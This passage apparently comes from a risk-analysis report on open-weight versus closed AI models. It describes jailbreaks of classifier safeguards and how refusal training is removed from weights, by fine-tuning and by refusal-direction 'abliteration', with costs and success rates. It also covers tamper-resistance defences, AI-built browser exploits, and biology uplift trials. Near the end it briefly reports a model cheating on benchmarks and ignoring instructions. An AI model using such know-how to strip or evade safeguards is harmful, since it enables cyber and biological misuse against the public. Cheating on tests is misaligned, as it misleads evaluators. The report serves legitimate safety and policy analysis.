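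Requests flagged by Fable 5's classifiers usually go to Opus 4.8, so the classifiers block access only to the skill Fable 5 has beyond Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the unprotected version of Fable 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. An attacker who fails to jailbreak Fable 5 can still try Opus 4.8, which has weaker safeguards, so an estimate of closed-model risk has to include the help Opus 4.8 can give.

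### Repairing a flaw and judging its severity

Because a closed model runs on its developer's machines, one repair reaches every user and attackers can't keep the old version. Anthropic made such a repair after the jailbreak that led to the government's June order. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and had it in place when access resumed on 1 July. The repair took less than three weeks, within the month that Clymer and colleagues allowed in their example, though the model was offline for most of that time.

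Anthropic's main evidence that the jailbreak was minor was that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The government had reacted as if the matter were grave, and the industry had no agreed way to settle such a dispute. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

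- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been severe, but one that reveals it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it. The scale therefore accounts for marginal risk, and the same jailbreak can become less serious as other models catch up.

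The scale could also clarify public claims about jailbreaks. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 and posted screenshots, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots did not show one. It said a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Anthropic has an interest in a demanding definition, so it matters that outsiders can apply the same scale.

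### False refusals and vetted access

Fable 5's classifiers were so cautious that they frustrated ordinary users. Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* that, at launch, even the question "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Fortune (2026). The repair in June introduced a new classifier that flagged more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic later adjusted the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests.

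Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing and exploit development, both of which are ordinary defensive work for security professionals. In penetration testing, an organisation hires people to break into its systems and find the weak points before attackers do. Defenders develop exploits to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing. When a defender's request triggers the classifiers, a weaker model answers it, so the defender may get less capable help than an attacker who jailbreaks Fable 5.

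OpenAI and Anthropic limit some cybersecurity capabilities to users they have vetted. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks who customers are and gives verified defenders abilities that it withholds from other GPT-5.5 users, such as large-scale automated searches for software flaws. Anthropic reserves Mythos 5 for selected partners. It expects to keep blocking high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it can better limit that work to people it trusts.

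An attacker who steals a vetted account, or gets one under false pretences, faces fewer classifiers. Testers spent hundreds of hours on Fable 5's classifiers, but their work provides no evidence about how hard it would be to get a vetted account in either way. A risk estimate should therefore include vetted access as a separate route with its own chance of failure.

### Novices and skilled teams

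Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice may know nothing about attacking AI models and is likely to start with jailbreaks that are already public. Good classifiers stop most of those, and account bans make it hard to experiment for long. The main danger is that someone more skilled publishes a universal jailbreak, which gives novices the same access until the developer fixes the flaw.

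In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), biology novices worked on difficult questions with several mid-2025 models, and 89.6% of them reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. They were answering test questions, many of which a developer might not want to block, and some participants had experience with prompting. The result shows that novices could get a lot of advanced biology from closed models, but it doesn't establish that they could get help with a weapon.

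Safeguards are a smaller obstacle for a skilled team, because spending seven hours of expert work, or even a week, on a jailbreak is a short delay in a project that lasts months. The team can keep a successful jailbreak secret, so the developer has to discover it through monitoring. The team still has to deal with bans, degraded answers and incomplete control over the model during long tasks, and it might decide that a less protected model is good enough.

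Skill at jailbreaking is also separate from expertise in the field of the attack. A person who is very good at manipulating AI models may know no biology, and could gain more from a jailbreak than a trained biologist would. An estimate that ranks all attackers on a single scale from novice to expert does not account for such a person.

### A range for estimates

None of these tests measured the share of real attackers whom safeguards stop. The following ranges are judgements that fit the results:

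| Share of attackers stopped | Strongly protected model and field | Weakly protected closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 90–95% | 0–50% |
| Skilled teams | 0–50% | Close to 0% |

The figure for novices allows for occasional failures. If safeguards normally stop 98% of novices but a universal jailbreak is public for one month of the year, the average for the year falls to about 90%. If the developer fixes the safeguards within a week, the average is 96%. For skilled teams, the low end of the range reflects the institute's record of finding universal jailbreaks. The high end allows for the institute's incomplete success against Fable 5 and for bans, which many tests leave out.

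If novices account for nearly all of the risk, releasing a strongly protected model's weights would multiply it by about 10 to 20. The increase is much smaller if some attackers are skilled. In the earlier mix, 50 skilled attackers each have a 1% chance of success and 950 novices each have a 0.05% chance. Safeguards that stop 95% of the novices and half of the skilled attackers reduce the expected events from 0.975 to 0.27 a year, so release would multiply the risk by 3.6. If the safeguards stop 90% of the novices and none of the skilled attackers, release would multiply it by only 1.8.

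Attackers can also choose among closed models or split harmful work across several. A risk estimate therefore depends on the safeguards of the least protected model that is capable enough for the attack. Strong safeguards on one model reduce the total risk only to the extent that it can do something harmful that the others can't.

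## Experiments on removing safeguards from weights

The worked example assumes that safeguards stop nobody once the weights are open. People usually assume this because researchers have repeatedly removed a model's refusal training for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. But the assumption also requires that the altered model keep the abilities an attacker wants, that attackers actually use an altered copy, and that the weights contain no other protection that gets in their way.

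### Two ways to remove refusals

The older method is to train the model further on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, which teaches it to answer such requests in general. This takes few computing resources with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

The other method edits the weights directly. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. Researchers average these lists separately for harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages, known as the refusal direction, is a pattern that is strong when the model is about to refuse. Researchers then change the weights so the model can no longer produce this pattern, an edit nicknamed "abliteration". According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), the edit takes a few hundred prompts and a single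 graphics processor. Some newer variants remove several directions at once, and others search for weight changes that make the model process harmful requests much as it processes harmless ones.

Both methods are meant only to make a model willing to answer. Malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI tried on gpt-oss before releasing it, is also meant to make the model better at the harmful task.

### Early results, 2023–2024

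*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the first experiments with further training, all from 2023. Qi and colleagues found that a few adversarial examples were enough to weaken a model's refusals. Even harmless training data weakened them, so a company that adapts an open model for ordinary work may damage its safeguards by accident. Yang and colleagues needed about 100 examples to weaken refusals. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA on Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model for its time, and spent less than $200 on computing. Their altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Gade and colleagues did the same to the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat.

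Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's safeguards through its developer's fine-tuning service. A developer can block this method by screening customers' training data or shutting the service down.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal numbers, in 13 chat models. Adding the pattern made the models refuse, and removing it largely stopped refusals, which was evidence that the pattern causes them. Removing it didn't require any examples of harmful answers.

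These models are now far behind the leading ones, and developers have had more than two years to respond. The results show that refusal training used to be easy to undo, but an estimate for a 2026 model needs newer evidence.

### Newer models

Young tested whether removal has become harder by comparing an older and a newer release in five pairs of models, most of them with 22 to 32 billion weights. Each model underwent four or five kinds of edit, including one of the newer search-based kind. A separate AI model then judged how many of 972 harmful requests each version refused. The table gives the refusal rate before editing and after whichever edit worked best:

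| Pair | Older model, before | Older model, after | Newer model, before | Newer model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 76.8% | 3.9% | 89.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma | 88.3% | 26.6% | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| OLMo | 83.2% | 3.6% | 84.1% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small | 55.7% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, smaller models | 72.1% | 4.7% | 88.5% | 18.0% |

Every model lost most of its refusals to at least one edit. The newer model kept more of its refusals in three pairs, about as many in one, and far fewer in the Gemma pair. Repeated runs of the same edit typically differed by about nine percentage points, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a difference between the paired models. Choosing the best of several noisy results also makes the edits look somewhat more reliable than they are. However, each edit was limited to 100 search attempts, and an attacker could make more.

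The choice of edit mattered more than the age of the model. One edit left the newer Gemma model refusing 90.1% of requests, slightly more than before, while another reduced its refusals to 0.6%. The three edits based on refusal directions left the newer OLMo model refusing between 42% and 68% of requests, but the search-based edit reduced that to 10.8%. A developer that tested only the common edits could therefore wrongly conclude that its model was resistant.

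Testers have also removed most refusals from much larger models. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that in an April 2026 study, an expert tester reduced the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 100% to 5% on standard tests. This took about 10 hours and less than $500 of computing. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that Anthropic reduced the refusal rate of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 from over 90% to between 2% and 12% for about $4,400.

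Some techniques fail on large models. *White box attacks on the best open weight model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes attempts to steer Kimi K2.5 by adding patterns to its internal numbers while it ran. Steering reduced the share of English answers with a pro-government political bias from about half to 7%, but was much less effective against refusals. The post suggests that this is because the developer added the political bias artificially, whereas a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests has many sources. But the failure of one simple technique is weak evidence of resistance, since further training worked on the same model.

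The newer figures are higher than Lermen and colleagues' $200, but the novice Clymer and colleagues describe, who has less than $30,000, could afford even $4,400. Skill is a bigger obstacle than money. An expert altered Kimi K2.5, and Anthropic estimated that a team with previous experience could have altered GLM-5.3 for about $1,200. A novice who tried to alter a very large model alone might well fail.

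### Ability after removal

Removing a model's refusals can't add to its knowledge. Young describes an experiment in which an edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, while its score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another experiment, altered programming models complied with requests to insert security flaws into code, but their success rate depended on their size. A small model without refusals may therefore comply with a request to help with an attack but provide no useful help.

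Removing safeguards can also damage a model, although the damage is often slight. GLM-5.3 did no worse on science questions after Anthropic altered it. To limit damage, automated editing tools check how much an edit changes the first word of a model's answers, but Young found that this check did not reliably reduce the loss of ability. Someone who alters a model therefore has to test it on the tasks that matter, and an analyst can't tell from a low refusal rate alone how useful the altered model is.

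Jailbreaks can reduce a model's accuracy more than removing safeguards from its weights does. In one experiment that Young cites, researchers trained models to refuse harmless questions so that they could safely check the answers after a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks reduced the models' accuracy by as much as 92%. Claude Opus 4 also lost a substantial part of its accuracy under jailbreaks in Anthropic's tests. These experiments used different models and questions, so the comparison is imprecise, but an attacker may get better answers from an altered open model than from a jailbroken closed model of similar ability.

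The few refusals that remain after an edit provide very little protection. If an edited model refuses 5% of requests, someone who asks 20 questions will get about one refusal, and can then rephrase the question or ask it again as often as they like.

### Altered copies in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to remove the safeguards themselves, because others have already done so. Casper and colleagues put the number of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands. That total probably includes many near-identical versions of the same model, and it is not evidence of how many people use the altered models or what they use them for. But with so many altered models available, it is hard to argue that safeguards are removed only in laboratory experiments.

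Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, according to Vonk. In the worked example, where the closed and open periods each lasted six months, a delay of a few days would hardly change the result.

The shared copies vary in quality. Many editing tools count refusals by searching for typical phrases, such as apologies, and in Young's tests this count differed from an AI judge's by an average of seven percentage points per model. In an informal report by a user of one tool, the phrase search found three to five refusals per 100 requests where an AI judge found more than 33. People who share a model may therefore advertise it as less restricted than it is. But some shared copies refuse fewer requests than a researcher's own version. A public version of the newer Qwen model refused 26.4% of Young's test requests, while the version Young made with the same type of edit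 refused 40.4%.

Very large models still need data-centre hardware after someone has altered them, but a hosting company can supply it. Renascence's *Open-weight AI models now sold with safety filters stripped* (2026) describes a startup that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals. The startup markets the service for security testing, though people can reportedly misuse it to get instructions for malware. Customers need neither the skill to alter the model nor the hardware to run it. The company could still ban customers, but it has little reason to be strict because its product is a model that doesn't refuse.

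One person can therefore remove the safeguards for everyone else. If 1,000 people use a copy that cost $4,400 to make, that is $4.40 per person, though the maker will often give the copy away.

### Models that refuse little as released

Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. In 2026 SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

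The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, got a more mixed result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Testers sent the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of 10 long tasks that involved building exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

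The difference probably comes from how the testers worded the tasks. A request that mentions sabotage is easy to recognise as harmful, but a defender could also ask for help building an exploit. An attacker who leaves out the purpose may therefore get the same help from GLM-5.2 as from a version with its refusals removed. This makes it reasonable to count GLM-5.2 as unsafeguarded for technical hacking work, even for attackers who would never look for an altered copy.

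The results are less clear in biology. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models CAISI tested, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models did. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. SaferAI used different questions and found no refusals at all, which is consistent with CAISI's results and shows how much a refusal rate depends on the questions asked. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model because it did not test versions with the refusals removed.

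### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers could justify counting some protection in risk estimates after releasing a model's weights if they could build safeguards that still work after the weights are altered. Researchers often measure this durability by the number of further training steps a safeguard withstands. Each step adjusts the weights slightly based on a batch of examples.

Casper and colleagues report that attackers consistently undo leading methods of safety training and unlearning (training meant to make a model forget something it knows) within dozens of fine-tuning steps. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Researchers who propose new defences often report that these resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best last only several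 hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes developers less willing to use them.

Other defences aim to stop edits to the refusal direction. Young's review of this research includes the following results, all on versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights:

| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
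|---|---|---|
| Training the model to keep refusing when the refusal direction is missing | 53% | 10% |
| Adding decoy directions that mislead the editing tool | 88.7% | 18% |
| Several defences designed against harmful fine-tuning, attacked with the best of 96 edits | 99% | 79–98% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks their inventors had in mind. The last row shows how badly defences can do when an opponent tries a different kind of attack many times. A developer has to choose its defence before publishing the weights, but attackers can study the finished model and try every method they know. A good result against one attack is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard will last.

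An unusual alternative is to train the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests once attackers remove its refusals. This might work best against novices, who can't easily recognise a wrong instruction. A trained chemist or biologist would be more likely to notice, and could then train the model further or use another one.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested how well data filtering survives an attack, using a model trained without material related to biological threats. The multi-stage filter added less than 1% to training compute but also discarded many harmless documents. The protection withstood thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, far more than any independently tested unlearning method.

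Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack using thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text may be harder. To remove refusals, an attacker only needs to make the model willing to answer, but to undo filtering, the attacker has to collect text that contains the missing knowledge. A skilled team could probably assemble the right scientific papers, but a novice wouldn't know which ones to choose. Casper and colleagues leave open how much of an obstacle this is. As with refusals, a team that restores the knowledge could publish the modified model so that others wouldn't have to repeat the work.

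An attacker may also be able to skip the training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a text that contained the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper, it could answer questions about biological threats effectively. Some unlearning techniques prevented this in the model as released, but failed after tampering. Many models can now search the web, so the user doesn't have to supply the text.

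Filtering may still limit a model's help on a long project, where the attacker has to know what to look for and judge whether a source is right. Human experts are better than novices at finding specialist information online, and models that know a subject may likewise be better at this than models that don't. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. If it is true, filtering mainly reduces the help novices get, since a trained biologist can supply the papers and spot the errors.

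Filtering also has to cover a whole field to work. It has succeeded when developers removed material on broad areas of science, but failed when they removed only niche scientific topics or tried to change simple behaviour such as offensive language. Filtering out a broad area also removes useful knowledge from the model, so a hospital or university that wants an open model for biology may prefer one whose developer did no filtering.

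### Counting released weights in an estimate

Refusal training in a released model probably stops some people, if only because they don't look for an altered copy. Suppose only 60% of the 1,000 attackers in the worked example use an altered copy, and the original model's refusals stop half of the rest. Then 800 get help, and the expected number of events is 0.8 a year instead of 1.0. If only 20% use an altered copy, the expected number is 0.6.

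If a closed model's safeguards stop 95% of attackers, it leads to 0.05 events, and release multiplies that risk by 12 to 16. Treating the open model as having no safeguards would raise the multiplier to 20, which doesn't change the conclusion. This assumption matters much more if the closed model's safeguards stop only half of the attackers. The closed model then leads to 0.5 events, and release adds only 0.1 if 20% of attackers use an altered copy, but an analyst who ignored the open model's remaining refusals would calculate an increase of 0.5.

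The people whom refusals stop are also likely to be the least dangerous, because someone who fails to download an altered model or pay for access to one is unlikely to complete an attack that requires months of technical work. Estimates of catastrophic misuse can therefore reasonably assume that refusal training in released weights stops almost nobody, provided that attackers can run the model or reach it through a permissive host. This assumption is less accurate for casual misuse such as abusive messages, where many people will use whatever model is at hand and give up after a refusal.

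Data filtering should be modeled differently, as a lower chance of success, because it reduces what the model can contribute even when it answers. In the earlier mix of 50 skilled attackers and 950 novices, an open model leads to 0.975 expected events a year. If filtering halves the novices' chance of success and leaves the skilled attackers' chance unchanged, the total falls to about 0.74. That is a useful reduction, but a strongly protected closed model brought the same total down to 0.27.

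## Worst-case tests of what open-weight models can do

An attacker who removes a model's refusals gets only as much help as the model can give. To measure that help, testers turn off the safeguards, or set tasks that don't trigger them, and try to get the best performance they can. Their results are relevant to one factor in the worked example, the 0.1% chance of success with a model's help, but seldom measure it directly. Most tests score a model on tasks that resemble parts of an attack. In a few, testers follow a whole attack on a test machine, or observe people working in a laboratory.

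### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger of the two models to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking tasks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can spend a million dollars or more on computing, and could continue training a model like gpt-oss but couldn't build one from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's best methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

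OpenAI's researchers began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to answer difficult questions with the help of a web browser. Early experiments showed that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. A novice probably could not have put together all of this training material.

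Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3, a closed model, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. They used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

| Biology test | Task | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
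| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a laboratory protocol | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in experts' own unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned model scored higher than human experts on the long answers but lower than experts at finding errors in protocols. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests. On average, gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

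Training for hacking achieved much less. The model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time poorly, using tools badly and giving up on promising approaches too early.

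An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching published source code for flaws, but an intruder who fails hundreds of times on a live network is likely to attract attention.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which a model reaches in biology when it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A model no better than o3 would also fall below that level. This part of the argument concerns absolute risk. o3 was no longer the most worrying closed model, because OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025.

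The comparison with other open models measures only marginal risk, which is the risk added beyond that of models anyone could download in mid-2025. It would have given the same result even if all four models had been very dangerous. Because small increases can add up over a series of releases, Wallace and colleagues recommend judging absolute risk as well.

The marginal comparison may also overstate what gpt-oss added, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model and tested its rivals as released. Other limits of the study could have made it understate the model's capabilities, since the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. "Worst case" here means the worst that one skilled team managed in 2025, and attackers can keep applying newer methods to the same weights.

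### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Open-weight models became much better at hacking over the following year. In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3, British and American government testers examined the model together. UK AISI / CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

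Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times in ten.

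The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary users face those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Kimi K3, though weaker, may therefore have been more useful to an attacker who can't jailbreak the closed models.

Three weeks later Z.AI, known in China as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and held back the weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. This figure comes from the launch, so the test conditions may have differed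 from the government's.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April, succeeded in 56. If both models had the same number of attempts, chance could easily produce a gap of six. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Attackers who want help with hacking may therefore not need to alter GLM-5.3's weights.

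Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells access to closed models, so it stands to gain if governments and customers come to see GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But testers with less at stake agree that the model is unusually capable:

- CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September, and its finding, which Fasano and colleagues quote, was that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.
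- Japan's AI Safety Institute rated its ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).
- The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks with several stages, and it completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading ones, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports.

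The claim that GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview has less support and depends mostly on Anthropic's count of exploits. The claim is compatible with Irregular's ranking, since Mythos Preview was about six months old by then and Anthropic had released stronger models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 about six months behind the best closed models.

### From a benchmark score to a completed attack

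A model can score high on a hacking benchmark and still have little ability to carry out a real attack, because each benchmark provides some of what an attacker would have to find or do alone.

| Benchmark | What the model starts with | What counts as success | What a real attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Software with a flaw that people already know about | Triggering the flaw | A flaw nobody has fixed, and a way to exploit it |
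| ExploitBench | A known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine | Milestones from a crash to running any code | An unpatched target, a way past its other protections, and a victim |
| The Last Ones | A foothold in a network with a deliberate route through it | Completing 32 steps | A way into the network, and a way to avoid its defenders |

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Claude Mythos 5's 83.8%. But the benchmark tests whether models can trigger known flaws, which is much easier than finding important new ones. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, cites a result from the paper that introduced CyberGym. AI systems searching for new flaws produced 759 crashes, which manual checking reduced to nine confirmed zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers). At that rate, an attacker would have to examine about 84 crashes to find each zero-day, though the models tested were older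 than GLM-5.3.

Z.AI has better evidence that its model can find real flaws. Working with universities and Chinese security companies, it reported 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them medium or high risk. Experts took part, so the total doesn't measure how many flaws a novice would have found with the same model.

Scores can also be too high because a model cheated. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in a separate set of tests, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it obtained some of its results. Wallace and colleagues had tried to prevent cheating in their tests of gpt-oss by blocking every website they could find that contained solutions to the challenges. Analysts who use a score in a risk estimate should check whether the testers took similar precautions.

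### Epoch's attacks on Firefox

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested something much closer to a complete attack. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it sends the updated browser to users. During this period, which security researchers call the patch gap, an attacker can study a fix, work out which flaw it repairs and attack users before they get the update. Mozilla describes the fixes as ordinary improvements, so an attacker first has to recognise which changes are security fixes.

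Ament, Edelman and Barry and their co-workers gave GLM-5.3 this task in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). The model had a copy of Firefox, some simple tools and the information public on the day each version was released. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that after an initial instruction to look for fixes that hadn't reached users, the model worked alone and chose the flaws and the method of attack itself. To succeed, it had to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

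GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could use the same method to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. None of the companies providing access to GLM-5.3 blocked the work, and the model did not refuse it. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and a real attacker could describe it the same way.

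The $1,000 does not include the cost of preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would probably pay between the two figures for a first exploit, and much closer to $1,000 for each later one. Someone who shared the finished set-up would save others most of the initial expense, just as people who publish altered models save others the work of removing refusals.

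The six successes were also not fully independent. A flaw from the patch gap wasn't enough on its own to get past Firefox's protections, so the model also used the same second flaw, which was not public, in its attacks on the most recent versions. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The same attack would now need another flaw in its place, and the study doesn't establish how much it would cost to find one.

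Epoch spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks against Chrome, and all of them failed. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Anthropic got a very different result, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3 ...* (2026), an AI-written news summary. It reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of the model, assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. The cost of a browser exploit depends heavily on the version under attack, what the model already knows about the flaw and how many protections the exploit has to defeat, so neither figure should be used in an estimate as the general cost of hacking Chrome.

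Even the Firefox attacks fall well short of catastrophic misuse. An attacker would still have to bring victims to the page, use the stolen data and avoid detection, and disabling something like an electricity grid would take far more work. But the attacks are the best evidence that an open-weight model can do a difficult part of an attack almost unaided. That part used to require expert skill or special access to the best closed models. Epoch doesn't say whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Defenders can shorten the patch gap, for example by keeping fixes private until the update is ready.

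### Trials with people in biology

A model can't grow a virus, so what it adds to biological risk depends on what people can do with its advice. The best evidence comes from uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet.

The first trials found that models helped little. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students about the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the biologists in that half had a version that would answer dangerous questions. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

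Two studies from 2026 tested the much stronger models of mid-2025, and they seem at first to disagree. Zhang and colleagues, whose participants had little trouble with safeguards, gave novices eight sets of difficult computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which means that many participants weren't using the models to their full ability.

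In the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with AI models or with the internet alone. The five tasks together represented the process of producing a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them.

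The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help). So few people finished the sequence that a trial of this size would usually not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate.

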